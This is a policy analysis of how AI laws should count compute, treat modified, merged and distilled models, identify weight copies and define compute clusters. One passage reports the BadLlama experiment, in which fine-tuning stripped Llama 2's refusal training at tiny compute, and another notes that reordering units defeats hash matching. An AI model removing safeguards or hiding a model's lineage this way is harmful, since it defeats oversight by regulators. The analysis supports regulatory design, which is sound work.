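California's definition of a frontier developer can miss both companies when one finishes the other's model, as it did with Alder, Birch and Heron. This can happen even if the first company has done nearly all the work. Suppose Alder trains a model called Wren with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells the weights to Cedar, which adds 10²⁵. Wren is now a frontier model at 1.05 × 10²⁶, but Cedar has used only a tenth of the threshold itself. Alder isn't covered either, unless an official can show that it meant to do the rest of the training itself. The official could try to cover Cedar by arguing that the state's counting clause adds the original run to later fine-tuning, so whoever finishes the model has used the total. But that reading would also make a frontier developer of anyone who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose weights the public can download)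 if the model's original training had exceeded 10²⁶.

In Europe, Alder would have been responsible for Wren since it passed 10²⁵ operations, and Cedar's 11 per cent would not change that. A state that wants to keep the higher threshold could require a short notice from anyone whose own training takes a model across it. Exempting those who use fewer than perhaps 10²⁴ operations would spare people who cross the threshold by accident, but Cedar would still have to file.

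### Substantial modification

The state laws also use criteria other than compute. Illinois, California and New York each require a separate transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. California's act does not define "substantially modified". Its clause on counting compute refers to "material" modifications, which may be a lower standard, so some training could count towards the compute threshold without requiring a new report.

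Heron's update, which took it from 9 × 10²⁵ operations to just over 10²⁶, is hard to classify. The result is not a modified version of a frontier model, because Heron was not one before the update. Alder might argue that it is not a new model either, because customers have used it for six months. A court would probably hold that it is a new frontier model, since it has only just become one, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by requiring a report whenever a deployed model first meets the definition.

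The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software for certain sensitive uses, but not for general-purpose models. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the change must come after the system has gone on the market, and the provider must not have planned for it in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A recital gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, so the law might treat a system as new even if its model weights are unchanged.

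This definition works for high-risk systems because they have a stated purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for low-risk use that someone later uses in a high-risk area, which clearly changes its purpose. General-purpose models have no such purpose to change. Asking whether a change affects compliance is also circular when the aim is to find out which duties apply.

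Pacchiardi and colleagues see more promise in exempting changes that the provider foresaw. The AI Act already does this for high-risk systems that keep learning in use, provided the provider has specified the changes in advance. For a large model, the provider would need to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for this and doubt one will appear soon.

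Unlike a numerical threshold, the word "substantial" lets an official cover a dangerous change that took very little computing. But the developer decides first, in private, and has an interest in calling the change minor. A regulator could keep the flexible word and publish a list of changes it will presume to be substantial.

### Changes in capability or risk

The Commission uses its one-third compute figure as a proxy for a broader test. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines call the figure an "indicative criterion", so a modification below one third could still qualify, but they give no example of one. Their definition of a general-purpose model, by contrast, includes explicit exceptions in both directions. The FAQ presents one third as a plain dividing line. Neither document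 is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a further set of answers from the Commission's AI Office also considers who has operational control of the resulting system.

Applying the broader test requires measuring the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two direct methods. One compares capability profiles (how well each model does in different areas), and the other compares the models' answers question by question. The second can find changes that the first misses. If two versions of Heron each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, their scores are identical, but there could be as many as 400 questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

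Both methods require extensive testing and, as with other capability tests, a modifier cannot use them to learn its duties in advance. A less demanding approach would be to predict the change from facts about the modification, such as the method, the compute and the amount of data. Pacchiardi and colleagues would first run experiments to find out which of these facts predict it. They leave the cut-off to policymakers.

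The available evidence suggests that compute alone is a poor predictor of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. McKernon and colleagues note that training after the main run usually takes far less compute but can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour, as with the reinforcement learning that made GPT-3 able to hold a conversation. They also describe BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and easily undid its training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it further. The experiment shows that a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, but Llama 2 is now old, and one experiment on it does not establish how easily the same method works on current models.

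The quantities involved are tiny. Suppose Birch fine-tunes Heron on ten million tokens of examples in which the model complies with dangerous requests:

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The one-third threshold for Heron, on the European count of 1.1 × 10²⁶, is about 3.7 × 10²⁵, more than a million times the compute this job used. Lowering the threshold would not help, because one low enough to catch this job would catch almost everyone who fine-tunes a large model for any purpose. It is better to keep the compute test for identifying companies that have done enough training to be held responsible for the resulting model, and to add a separate trigger for changes to safety. Alder's transparency report describes the risks it assessed. A modifier that knowingly removes a safeguard that assessment relied on should have to report the removal, however little compute it used. Many people who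 remove safeguards from open-weight models will never file a report, so the duty would mainly reach companies that sell the modified models.

### Merging and distillation

A modified model usually has one parent, but a merged model has two or more. In the simplest merging method, an engineer takes two models of the same design and averages each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. This tends to work best when the models descend from a common checkpoint. Merging models of Heron's size this way takes only about a trillion operations, which a laptop can do.

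When someone combines the weights of existing models, the Commission counts the compute used to train those models toward the new model's total. Suppose a base model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and two companies each developed it further with another 4 × 10²⁴. Each company's model has a total of 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold for systemic risk. Birch downloads both models and averages their weights on a laptop. The merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ if the shared base counts once, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ if it counts twice, and both totals exceed the threshold.

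Whether Birch is now a provider is less clear. Its own averaging used far less than a third of either parent's compute, but if the second parent's training counts as part of the modification to the first, the modification is far above a third. The guidelines do not resolve this. The merged model may also behave much like its parents, in which case the compute total overstates how much has changed. Still, leaving nobody answerable for a model above the threshold would be a poor result, and the simplest fix would be to treat whoever releases a merged model as its provider for notification purposes.

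In distillation, a model learns another model's behaviour without copying its weights. For the student that Alder trained on Heron's output, the Commission counts the compute used to train the student and, if the text is private, the compute Heron used to write it, but not the compute used to train Heron. With private text, the student's total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold. If Alder made the text publicly accessible, the compute used to write it would no longer count, because nobody could reliably tell the text from other public data, and the total would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

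Whether the student counts as a new model again depends on who made it. The Commission lists distillation, along with merging and quantisation, among the techniques a provider may use to develop a single model, so Alder's student could count as Heron even though they share no weights. If Birch bought Heron's answers through the public interface and trained an identical student on them, Birch would have a new model of its own.

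A register should not follow the Commission here. If testers find that Heron gives dangerous advice in some situation, an official will want to know which other models may do the same, including the student, whoever trained it. Each entry should allow for several parents and distinguish models whose weights the developer used from models whose output it trained on. Developers can identify the first kind fairly easily. The second is harder to identify because text from other companies' models is now all over the web, so the duty to name a teacher should probably cover only deliberate distillation.

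### One entry per family

A full report on every version would give officials too much to read, and one report per product name would soon be out of date. McKernon and colleagues propose registering models by family. Their precedent comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which allows one entry for medicines that have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength, but asks for a separate entry if the drug enters the body by a different route.

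Under the proposal, a family's entry would describe in full only the version that ranks highest on each of four measures: parameters, training compute, amount of data, and specific dangerous capabilities. A later version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous high by about 20 per cent on any measure. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Models released more than two years after the first registration would go into a new family, because better methods may by then have made models of the same size much more capable. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year, rather than report quarterly as the US Commerce Department had envisaged.

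Heron used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so its compute trigger is 1.32 × 10²⁶. The extra 1.2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning does not reach the trigger and would only add a name to the register. Removing Heron's refusals would also only add a name. The fourth measure is meant to catch changes like these, but McKernon and colleagues accept that reliable tests for it did not exist when they wrote. The medical precedent is weaker for the same reason, since pharmacologists can roughly predict the effect of doubling a dose, but nobody can yet do that for a round of fine-tuning.

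The 20 per cent rule also needs a fixed starting point. If each version reported only by name becomes the new baseline, Alder could double Heron's compute through four increases of 19 per cent without filing a second full report. Measuring from the last version that Alder described in full would prevent this.

Developers have an incentive to put all their models into one family. McKernon and colleagues would counter this by holding every member to the rules for the most capable one, and by requiring all members to have the same security and the same open or closed status. A company that filed a small, harmless model alongside Heron would then have to guard it like Heron. This deters developers only if the shared rules are burdensome. McKernon and colleagues want their register mostly to collect information at first, and in such a register, grouping its models would save Alder work and add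 almost no obligations.

The family is therefore useful for sparing developers repetition, but it is too loose to be the unit, which should be the released version. Each version would get a short entry listing its identifier, release date, parent models, the compute added since the last full report and the company that made the changes. Alder already has this information, so the entry should take minutes. A full report would be needed only when a version passes the 20 per cent mark, does markedly better on a test for a dangerous capability, loses a safeguard, or has its weights published or sold to a new developer. Officials would also need a way to check that the file Alder labels as a given version is the one it registered.

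## Can model weights be identified from copy to copy?

An official can check that a file is the version of Heron that Alder registered by computing a short code from the file and comparing it with the one in the register. This works well for exact copies, but companies that run models routinely alter the files, and a thief has good reason to do the same. Officials therefore also need a way to recognise altered copies, whose codes no longer match.

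A weights file is a long list of numbers arranged in tables, with a short header that software uses to read them. Developers commonly store each number in 16 bits, so a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 0.5 terabytes. Heron has half as many parameters and needs half the space. Files of this size fit on a portable drive, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can move 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so Alder would not discover a theft by noticing a missing file.

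### Exact copies

The short code is a cryptographic hash. In SHA-256, a widely used method, the computation goes as follows:

1. The program treats the file as one long string of bits and pads the end so that it divides evenly into blocks of 512 bits.
2. It takes a fixed starting value of 256 bits and mixes in the first block through 64 rounds of simple operations, which gives a new 256-bit value.
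3. It mixes the second block into that value, then the third, and so on. Heron's terabyte makes about 16 billion blocks.
4. The value left after the last block is the hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

The same file gives the same hash on any machine. Two different files could in principle have the same hash, but there are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes and nobody has found such a pair. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash either, so Alder could give it to a regulator without revealing a trade secret.

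A trivial change to the weights alters the hash as much as a large one does. If someone changes one of Heron's weights from 0.137 to 0.138, the block that contains it produces a different value, which feeds into every later step, and about half the bits of the final hash flip. Comparing the old and new hashes therefore can't show that the two files are almost identical.

Quantisation has the same effect. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software that shrinks Heron must round its weights, and 0.137 and 0.141 may become the same number. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones. Repackaging can also prevent a match, even without changing any weights. A cloud company might split Heron into a hundred smaller files so that it loads faster, and none of them would match the registered hash.

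A regulator could solve the repackaging problem by prescribing a standard order and number format for the weights. The developer would hash each table separately and then hash the list of those hashes. Comparing the separate hashes would also show which tables had changed between two versions. Rounding is manageable too when the holder is honest, because Alder can register the hash of each compressed version it issues alongside that of the original.

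Neither measure helps against someone who wants to hide a copy. The units in a layer of the model have no natural order, so an engineer can swap two of them, together with the weights leading in and out, and the model will do the same calculation even though the hashes of the affected weight tables change. While a matching hash is excellent evidence that two files are the same, a mismatch is therefore very weak evidence that they are different models.

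### Altered copies

Other tests look for similarity instead of an exact match. Some rely on a fingerprint that the developer plants, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Others, called provenance tests, use traces that ordinary training leaves behind.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models are related by comparing their weights. A model's weights begin as random values, so two models that began separately should be no more alike than chance would allow, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps traces of its parent's starting values. The basic test measures how similar two sets of weights are, then repeats the measurement on simulated versions of the models that would have been equally likely if the two were unrelated. If the real pair is far more alike than the simulated ones, the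 models probably share an ancestor. The researchers tested all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

This design lets the official choose the rate of false alarms. With a cut-off of one in ten thousand, the test should wrongly link unrelated models no more than once in ten thousand comparisons. But that guarantee depends on assumptions about how the models were trained, and reordering the units can defeat the basic test. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches up the corresponding parts of the two models. It still works when units are reordered, and even when some layers are retrained, but it has no exact guarantee about errors.

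Both tests need the two sets of weights, so an official who can only send questions to a suspect service has to compare answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether two models gave the same output to the same prompts more often than unrelated models would. In a trial on more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the models that were derived from another, and 90 to 95 per cent of those it flagged as derived were correctly identified.

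These are good results, but the largest model had 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Heron's 500 billion, and a regulator would be searching under harder conditions. Suppose an official screens 2,000 services, 20 of which secretly run versions of Heron, using a test that finds 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unrelated ones. The test would flag 17 of the 20, along with about 40 unrelated services. A positive result would therefore justify asking a company for its records, or for its weights for a more exact test, but would not justify a fine.

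The two kinds of test can also disagree without either being wrong. Alder's distilled student began with random weights, so a comparison of weights should show no relation to Heron, while a comparison of answers might link them. A register would need both tests to distinguish parents whose weights the developer used from parents whose output the developer trained on.

### Weights, copies, keys and transfers

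In a law, "the weights" may mean a particular set of numbers, a file on a particular machine, or whatever weights a company controls, and each meaning supports different duties.

The set of numbers is an abstraction, like the text of a novel rather than a printed copy. In this sense, Tern has one set of weights, however many copies exist. This is the right unit for duties concerning who trained a model, how much compute they used, which parent model they started from, and what the tests found, because making another copy changes none of these facts.

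A stored copy has a location, so regulators can require whoever holds it to guard it, let an inspector examine it or delete it. Registering every copy would be impractical, because each group of chips that serves Tern's customers loads the weights into its own memory, and a busy cloud company may create and erase hundreds of such copies in a day. A register could instead list the sites where a company may keep the weights and who runs each one. Alder and its contractors already need such a list to secure the weights.

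Someone who holds a copy of a model may be unable to use it. If Basalt stores Tern in encrypted form and Alder keeps the key, Basalt could lose the file but could not run the model. Duties to vet staff, log access and shut down a service belong with whoever controls access, which here is Alder, regardless of who owns or possesses the file under property law.

A change of custody has a date, a sender and a recipient, so it is the natural trigger for a notice of sale, an export licence or a report of theft. But the sender usually keeps a copy. When Alder licenses Tern to a cloud company, the register should therefore add the company as a holder and keep Alder's entry, rather than replace one with the other as a car register would. It should remove a holder only on confirmation that the holder has deleted its copies, which an outsider can hardly verify.

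### Reports and export licences

Executive Order 14110 required companies to keep reporting who owned model weights, who held them and how they were protected, according to a summary by Convergence Analysis, a research group. Commerce's proposal later listed the same facts. For Tern, Alder would have named itself, Basalt and the cloud company. This would give officials a list of places to ask about after a leak, but the list couldn't include holders the developer didn't know about.

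The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights on the US export-control list. It created a classification, 4E091, for the "parameters" of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and it defined parameters as any values learned during training. The rule put no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an app or programming interface while the weights stayed where they were.

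Officials would normally refuse a licence to send such weights abroad unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 other listed places, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters in those places could often avoid applying. One condition was that the weights be kept in a facility meeting baseline security requirements (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The scheme thus defined the controlled weights by how they were trained, required a licence when custody changed, and regulated where copies could be stored.

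The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this strictness by how easily weights can be copied. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights once could keep all of the model's capabilities permanently, and it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading, whereas smuggling a chip abroad transfers only that chip.

The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to US export law. They remained controlled after fine-tuning or quantisation, even if the developer did that work on other chips. This is sensible, since a compressed model can do most of what the original can. But the hash of a 4-bit version would match nothing on file, and the classification contained no identifier for recognising such a copy. An official who found one on a foreign server would have had to establish its origin from company records or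 a provenance test.

Its counting rule was stricter than those in the state laws. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data written by a single other model, the operations spent on writing that data counted towards 10²⁶. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations that had trained it counted as well. Alder's student learned entirely from Heron's private output:

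3 × 10²⁴ (training the student) + 10²⁵ (writing the data) + 9 × 10²⁵ (training Heron) = 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

Heron's count would have been only 9 × 10²⁵ at its first release, unless more than a tenth of its training used worked solutions that another model had written for it. Alder might therefore have needed a licence to export the student but not the teacher, which is ten times the student's size. This is odd, but the provision did close the distillation gap that the state laws leave open.

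Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models made from them with limited further training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the classification uses 2.5 × 10²⁵. If Plover's weights had been public, Birch's version, with 2 × 10²⁵ operations added, would have been exempt. Cedar's version, with 4 × 10²⁵ added, would have needed a licence unless Cedar published it too.

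A further exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open one. A model qualified if it had used fewer operations than someone would need, with the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a range of common benchmarks. Exporters could use official guidance to decide whether a model qualified, or ask the bureau to classify it. The rationale was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. One company could therefore end the controls on a competitor's weights by publishing its own.

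None of this was tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear during that time which parts were still valid.

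The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the earlier rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule had "never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091 and the provision on foreign-produced weights among the parts removed. There is therefore no record of whether exporters could classify their weights correctly, or whether officials could have detected an unlicensed transfer over a network.

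### Reporting a theft

The state laws address custody by requiring reports after something has gone wrong. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's amended RAISE Act has a similar duty with a general deadline of 72 hours.

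Incidents of this kind include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems). But California's definition covers these events only if they result in death or bodily injury. Suppose Alder finds on 1 June that an intruder copied Tern from Basalt's storage in May. If nobody has been hurt, the theft does not meet that part of the definition, so Alder may have nothing to report under it until someone uses the stolen copy to cause death or injury. By then the intruder may have passed the weights on many times.

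The first version of New York's act was better on this point because it made theft, unauthorised access or accidental release of the weights reportable if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not any harm had followed. That wording still leaves room to argue about how much a given theft increases the risk. A simpler rule for models above the frontier threshold would make any confirmed copying of the full weights by an outsider reportable within a few days.

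A useful report would include the hashes of the stolen version, so that a cloud company could recognise the file if a customer uploaded it unaltered. It would also list the safeguards that depended on Alder's interface rather than on the weights, because the thief's copy will run without them. Failed attempts could go into a periodic summary, since large companies face attempted intrusions constantly and officials would learn little from a separate report on each.

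A rule based on changes of custody works well for sales and licences, where both parties keep records, but less well for theft, which the thief tries to conceal. Basalt may be the first to notice a terabyte leaving its network, but the state duties do not apply to it because it is not a frontier developer. Alder can report only what it learns from its own monitoring or its contractors.

### After publication

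Suppose Alder lets anyone download Plover's weights for free. Within days there may be thousands of copies on company servers, university machines and private computers. A register of holders would be out of date before it was finished. Access would no longer be unauthorised, Alder would have no access key to revoke, and an order to delete the weights would remove only the copies held by people who chose to obey it.

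The Bureau of Industry and Security had other reasons for exempting open weights. It judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, because small firms could build products on the models and independent researchers could study their safety. It also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when it wrote the rule. A legislature that weighed the risks differently could restrict publication, but it could not make tracking work once the weights were published.

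Facts about origin are unaffected. Alder still trained Plover on certain dates with a certain amount of compute, and it still has its test results. A register can still require Alder to report those facts and the hash of the official release. Anyone who downloads Plover from an unfamiliar site can then use the hash to check that nobody has tampered with it, and companies that sell modified versions can cite it to identify the parent model.

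Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to test whether another model was derived from it. To compare a suspect model with Tern, an official needs Alder's cooperation or a court order to see Tern's weights. Plover's weights are public, so any university that can obtain the suspect model's weights can run the comparison. It may find that a product advertised as a company's own work was derived from Plover.

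A leak should be treated differently from a deliberate release. If a thief posts Tern online, tracking individual copies becomes as pointless as it is for Plover, but the register should record the event as a theft, and Alder should still have to report it. Otherwise a company could escape its custody duties through poor security. For a deliberate release, Alder has to notify officials before the upload, while it can still change its mind.

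## What counts as one compute cluster?

A compute cluster is much easier to find than a file of model weights, which a thief can copy overnight. The cluster's chips fill whole buildings, take months to install and can draw as much power as a town. Deciding where one cluster ends and the next begins is harder, because operators join and divide groups of chips with cables and software. Whether a cluster passes a legal threshold depends on which chips an official adds together.

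### Five possible boundaries

Suppose Basalt has 50,000 chips on one site, 30,000 in the first building and 20,000 in the second. Another company rents a room in the first building for 5,000 chips of its own, on a separate network. Basalt also has 15,000 chips in another city, connected to the main site by long-distance fibre.

| Boundary | Largest cluster |
|---|---|
| Building | 35,000 chips, including the other company's |
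| Site | 55,000, including the other company's |
| Network | 50,000, or 65,000 if the long-distance link is fast enough to count |
| Owner | 65,000, all of them Basalt's |
| Ability to share a job | 50,000 or 65,000, depending on the software and the job |

A building is the easiest of these to inspect, but Basalt can train Tern across its two buildings, while the other company's chips down the corridor can't be part of that training. Ownership directly identifies a responsible person, though it groups chips that may never work together, and a company can spread its chips among subsidiaries. The ability to share a job is closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is also the hardest to see from outside.

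### The thresholds of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110 combined several of these boundaries in its interim test. A group of machines counted if it stood in a single data centre, was connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had what Convergence Analysis call a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second. The connection could be transitive, so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even though no cable joins A to C.

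Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Basalt would have had to report because it held the machines, regardless of who was renting them. Using the theoretical maximum avoids arguments about utilisation, because an official can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed in the maker's specification.

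Commerce's 2024 proposal dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre, so Basalt's two buildings would have counted together, and perhaps the distant one as well. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower wiring however many chips they had. The wording leaves some doubt about whether each cable has to exceed 300 or only their combined speed. Ten cables of 100 gigabits each would pass only if their speeds were added together.

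The proposal also specified that the speed was "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers advertise double the normal speed for models in which half the weights are zero in a suitable pattern. Developers rarely train models this way, so using the advertised figure would have overstated how fast a cluster could usually train them.

The Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training large models when the order appeared, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. The number needed to reach the threshold is:

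10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. But neither text said which number format to use, and the choice changes the count:

| Arithmetic | Operations per second on one H100 | Chips needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 |

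Both texts referred to operations for training AI, which rules out number formats too imprecise for training. But developers do train in 8-bit arithmetic, so an operator with 70,000 chips could have disputed an official's claim that it had a cluster to report.

Basalt's 50,000 chips each perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they reach half the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and exactly 10²⁰ in 8-bit. The order would have covered Basalt based on the 8-bit figure. The proposal would have covered it only with at least one more chip, because it required more than 10²⁰.

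Yet this cluster takes Tern past 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Under the proposal, Alder would have had to report the run, but Basalt might not have had to report the machines, in which case officials would have had no independent record to compare with Alder's. A legislature can avoid this by deriving the cluster threshold from the run threshold. To cover every cluster that could perform 10²⁶ operations within six months at 40 per cent utilisation, it would set the threshold at about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 16,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

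### Access sold to restricted customers

The US export rule of November 2026 has a very different threshold, because it concerns who uses the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. (US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".) A company in China that could not buy the best American chips had apparently been free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

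The rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. WilmerHale explains that anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre gives, or will give, restricted customers more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. Restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. It allows no licence exceptions, and officials decide applications case by case.

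Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings. The H100's rating, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives as 15,832, is the same whether the calculation uses its 16-bit or its 8-bit speed:

989.5 × 16 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

TPP therefore removes most of the dispute about number formats, but some of it remains for newer chips. National Law Review lists a TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its successor, the B300. Nvidia's specifications give both chips about the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The B300's rating is higher because it is faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which helps mainly with running models, and exporters have to use a chip's highest rating. It takes 334 B200s to pass the threshold but only 223 B300s, even though the 223 B300s together perform about a third fewer 16-bit operations.

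The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule covers computing power that can be used "for training or running of advanced SI models". The arithmetic supports running better than training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s need about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. But if they ran Heron, which needs about 10¹⁵ operations to write a thousand-token answer, they could produce some 26 million such answers a day at the same utilisation. That utilisation is optimistic for running a model, but even a quarter of the output would be a substantial service.

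The threshold of 758 chips counts only chips rented to restricted customers, so the drop from 101,000 does not mean that the government is now concerned with smaller facilities. Suppose Basalt opens a data centre in Norway with 50,000 H100s, a total of 792 million TPP. Section 744.24 requires no licence if Basalt rents none of them to restricted customers, or if it rents 700 to a Chinese company, because the access provided is then 11.1 million TPP. If it rents out 800, the access provided is 12.7 million TPP and the data centre is over the threshold. On the wording of the rule, Basalt's next shipment of chips to the data centre then appears to need a licence even if the chips are for a Norwegian hospital, because the test applies to the data centre receiving them.

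A facility can also be too small for section 744.24 and still need a licence. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau now reads an older provision, section 744.23, as covering any data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If a Chinese company rented 600 chips in a 1,000-chip data centre, it would have access to only 9.5 million TPP but use 60 per cent of the facility. In Basalt's Norwegian data centre, the same 600 chips would make up just over 1 per cent of the total.

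Neither provision covers every restricted customer. National Law Review notes that the new rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because the chips have not left the country. Computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests existing products or posts, is also exempt as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. If the system starts generating its own advertisements, the exemption no longer applies and the chips count towards the threshold.

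How to count several customers is less clear. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from Basalt in Norway. Each has access to about 4.8 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. WilmerHale say the calculation counts the access that restricted companies receive at the data centre, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's guide, instead refers to access for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track the total for each customer group. The combined total is easier to defend as policy, because a company could otherwise lower its total by renting through several separate firms. An operator that uses the combined total is also safe under either reading.

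TPP also measures speed, so it does not show how long anyone used the chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for an hour exceeds the 12 million TPP threshold and gets about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. A customer that rents 700 for a year stays below the threshold and gets 8.7 × 10²⁴, about six thousand times as many. A reporting law that copies this threshold should add a second figure, for chip-hours over a quarter, which operators already calculate for invoices.

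### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The text expressly includes both digital and physical links. If Basalt rents 500 H100s in Norway and 500 in Japan to the same Chinese company, each site provides 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. Basalt's suppliers therefore need a licence if the two sites are linked, but not if they are separate.

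Morrison Foerster join the three functions with "and", while Katten join them with "or". The difference matters because many companies copy data to a second site every night as a backup. On Katten's wording, that alone might link the sites, even though no job ever runs across them. The phrase "as a unified whole" points towards the narrower reading, and Holland & Knight similarly describe linked sites as operating as a single pooled resource. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the matter by stating that backup alone does not link two sites.

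Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest. This would keep the sites legally unlinked, but it might not stop a customer from linking them itself. The same Chinese company could rent 500 chips from Basalt and 500 from a competitor, and connect them over the internet. Neither operator would know the customer's total, and only an authority that received reports from both could calculate it.

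### Training across sites

Whether such a link is useful for training depends on how often the sites have to exchange data. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its share of a batch of text and calculates a correction for every weight. The groups then average their corrections and update their weights before starting the next batch.

Suppose Heron learns from batches of 20 million tokens on Basalt's 50,000 chips, with half of the chips at each of two sites. One batch takes:

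6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 40 per cent utilisation, so they finish a batch in three seconds. The corrections, at 16 bits for each of Heron's 500 billion weights, total 8 × 10¹² bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second needs 80 seconds to carry them, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. A link a hundred times as fast needs only 0.8 seconds, and some of that can overlap with the calculations. Sites can therefore train together in the ordinary way if their owner has paid for a very fast connection, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023.

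The alternative is to exchange less often. Each site can train its own copy of the model for, say, 500 batches before the sites combine their results. Those batches take 25 minutes, so an 80-second exchange adds about 5 per cent to the training time. Researchers at Google DeepMind described a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. They tested it on models far smaller than Heron, and it is less certain that a frontier developer could use it without losing some model quality.

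If it does work at that scale, a test based on network speed can miss sites that train a model together. The 2024 proposal would have treated Basalt's two sites as separate clusters because their link is slower than 300 gigabits per second, although they can train one model with little delay. Lowering the threshold would not help much. Sites linked at 10 gigabits per second could still train a model together, with each exchange taking about 13 minutes and the run taking about 50% longer. Ordinary offices have connections of that speed, so a threshold low enough to cover these sites would group almost all data centres into one cluster.

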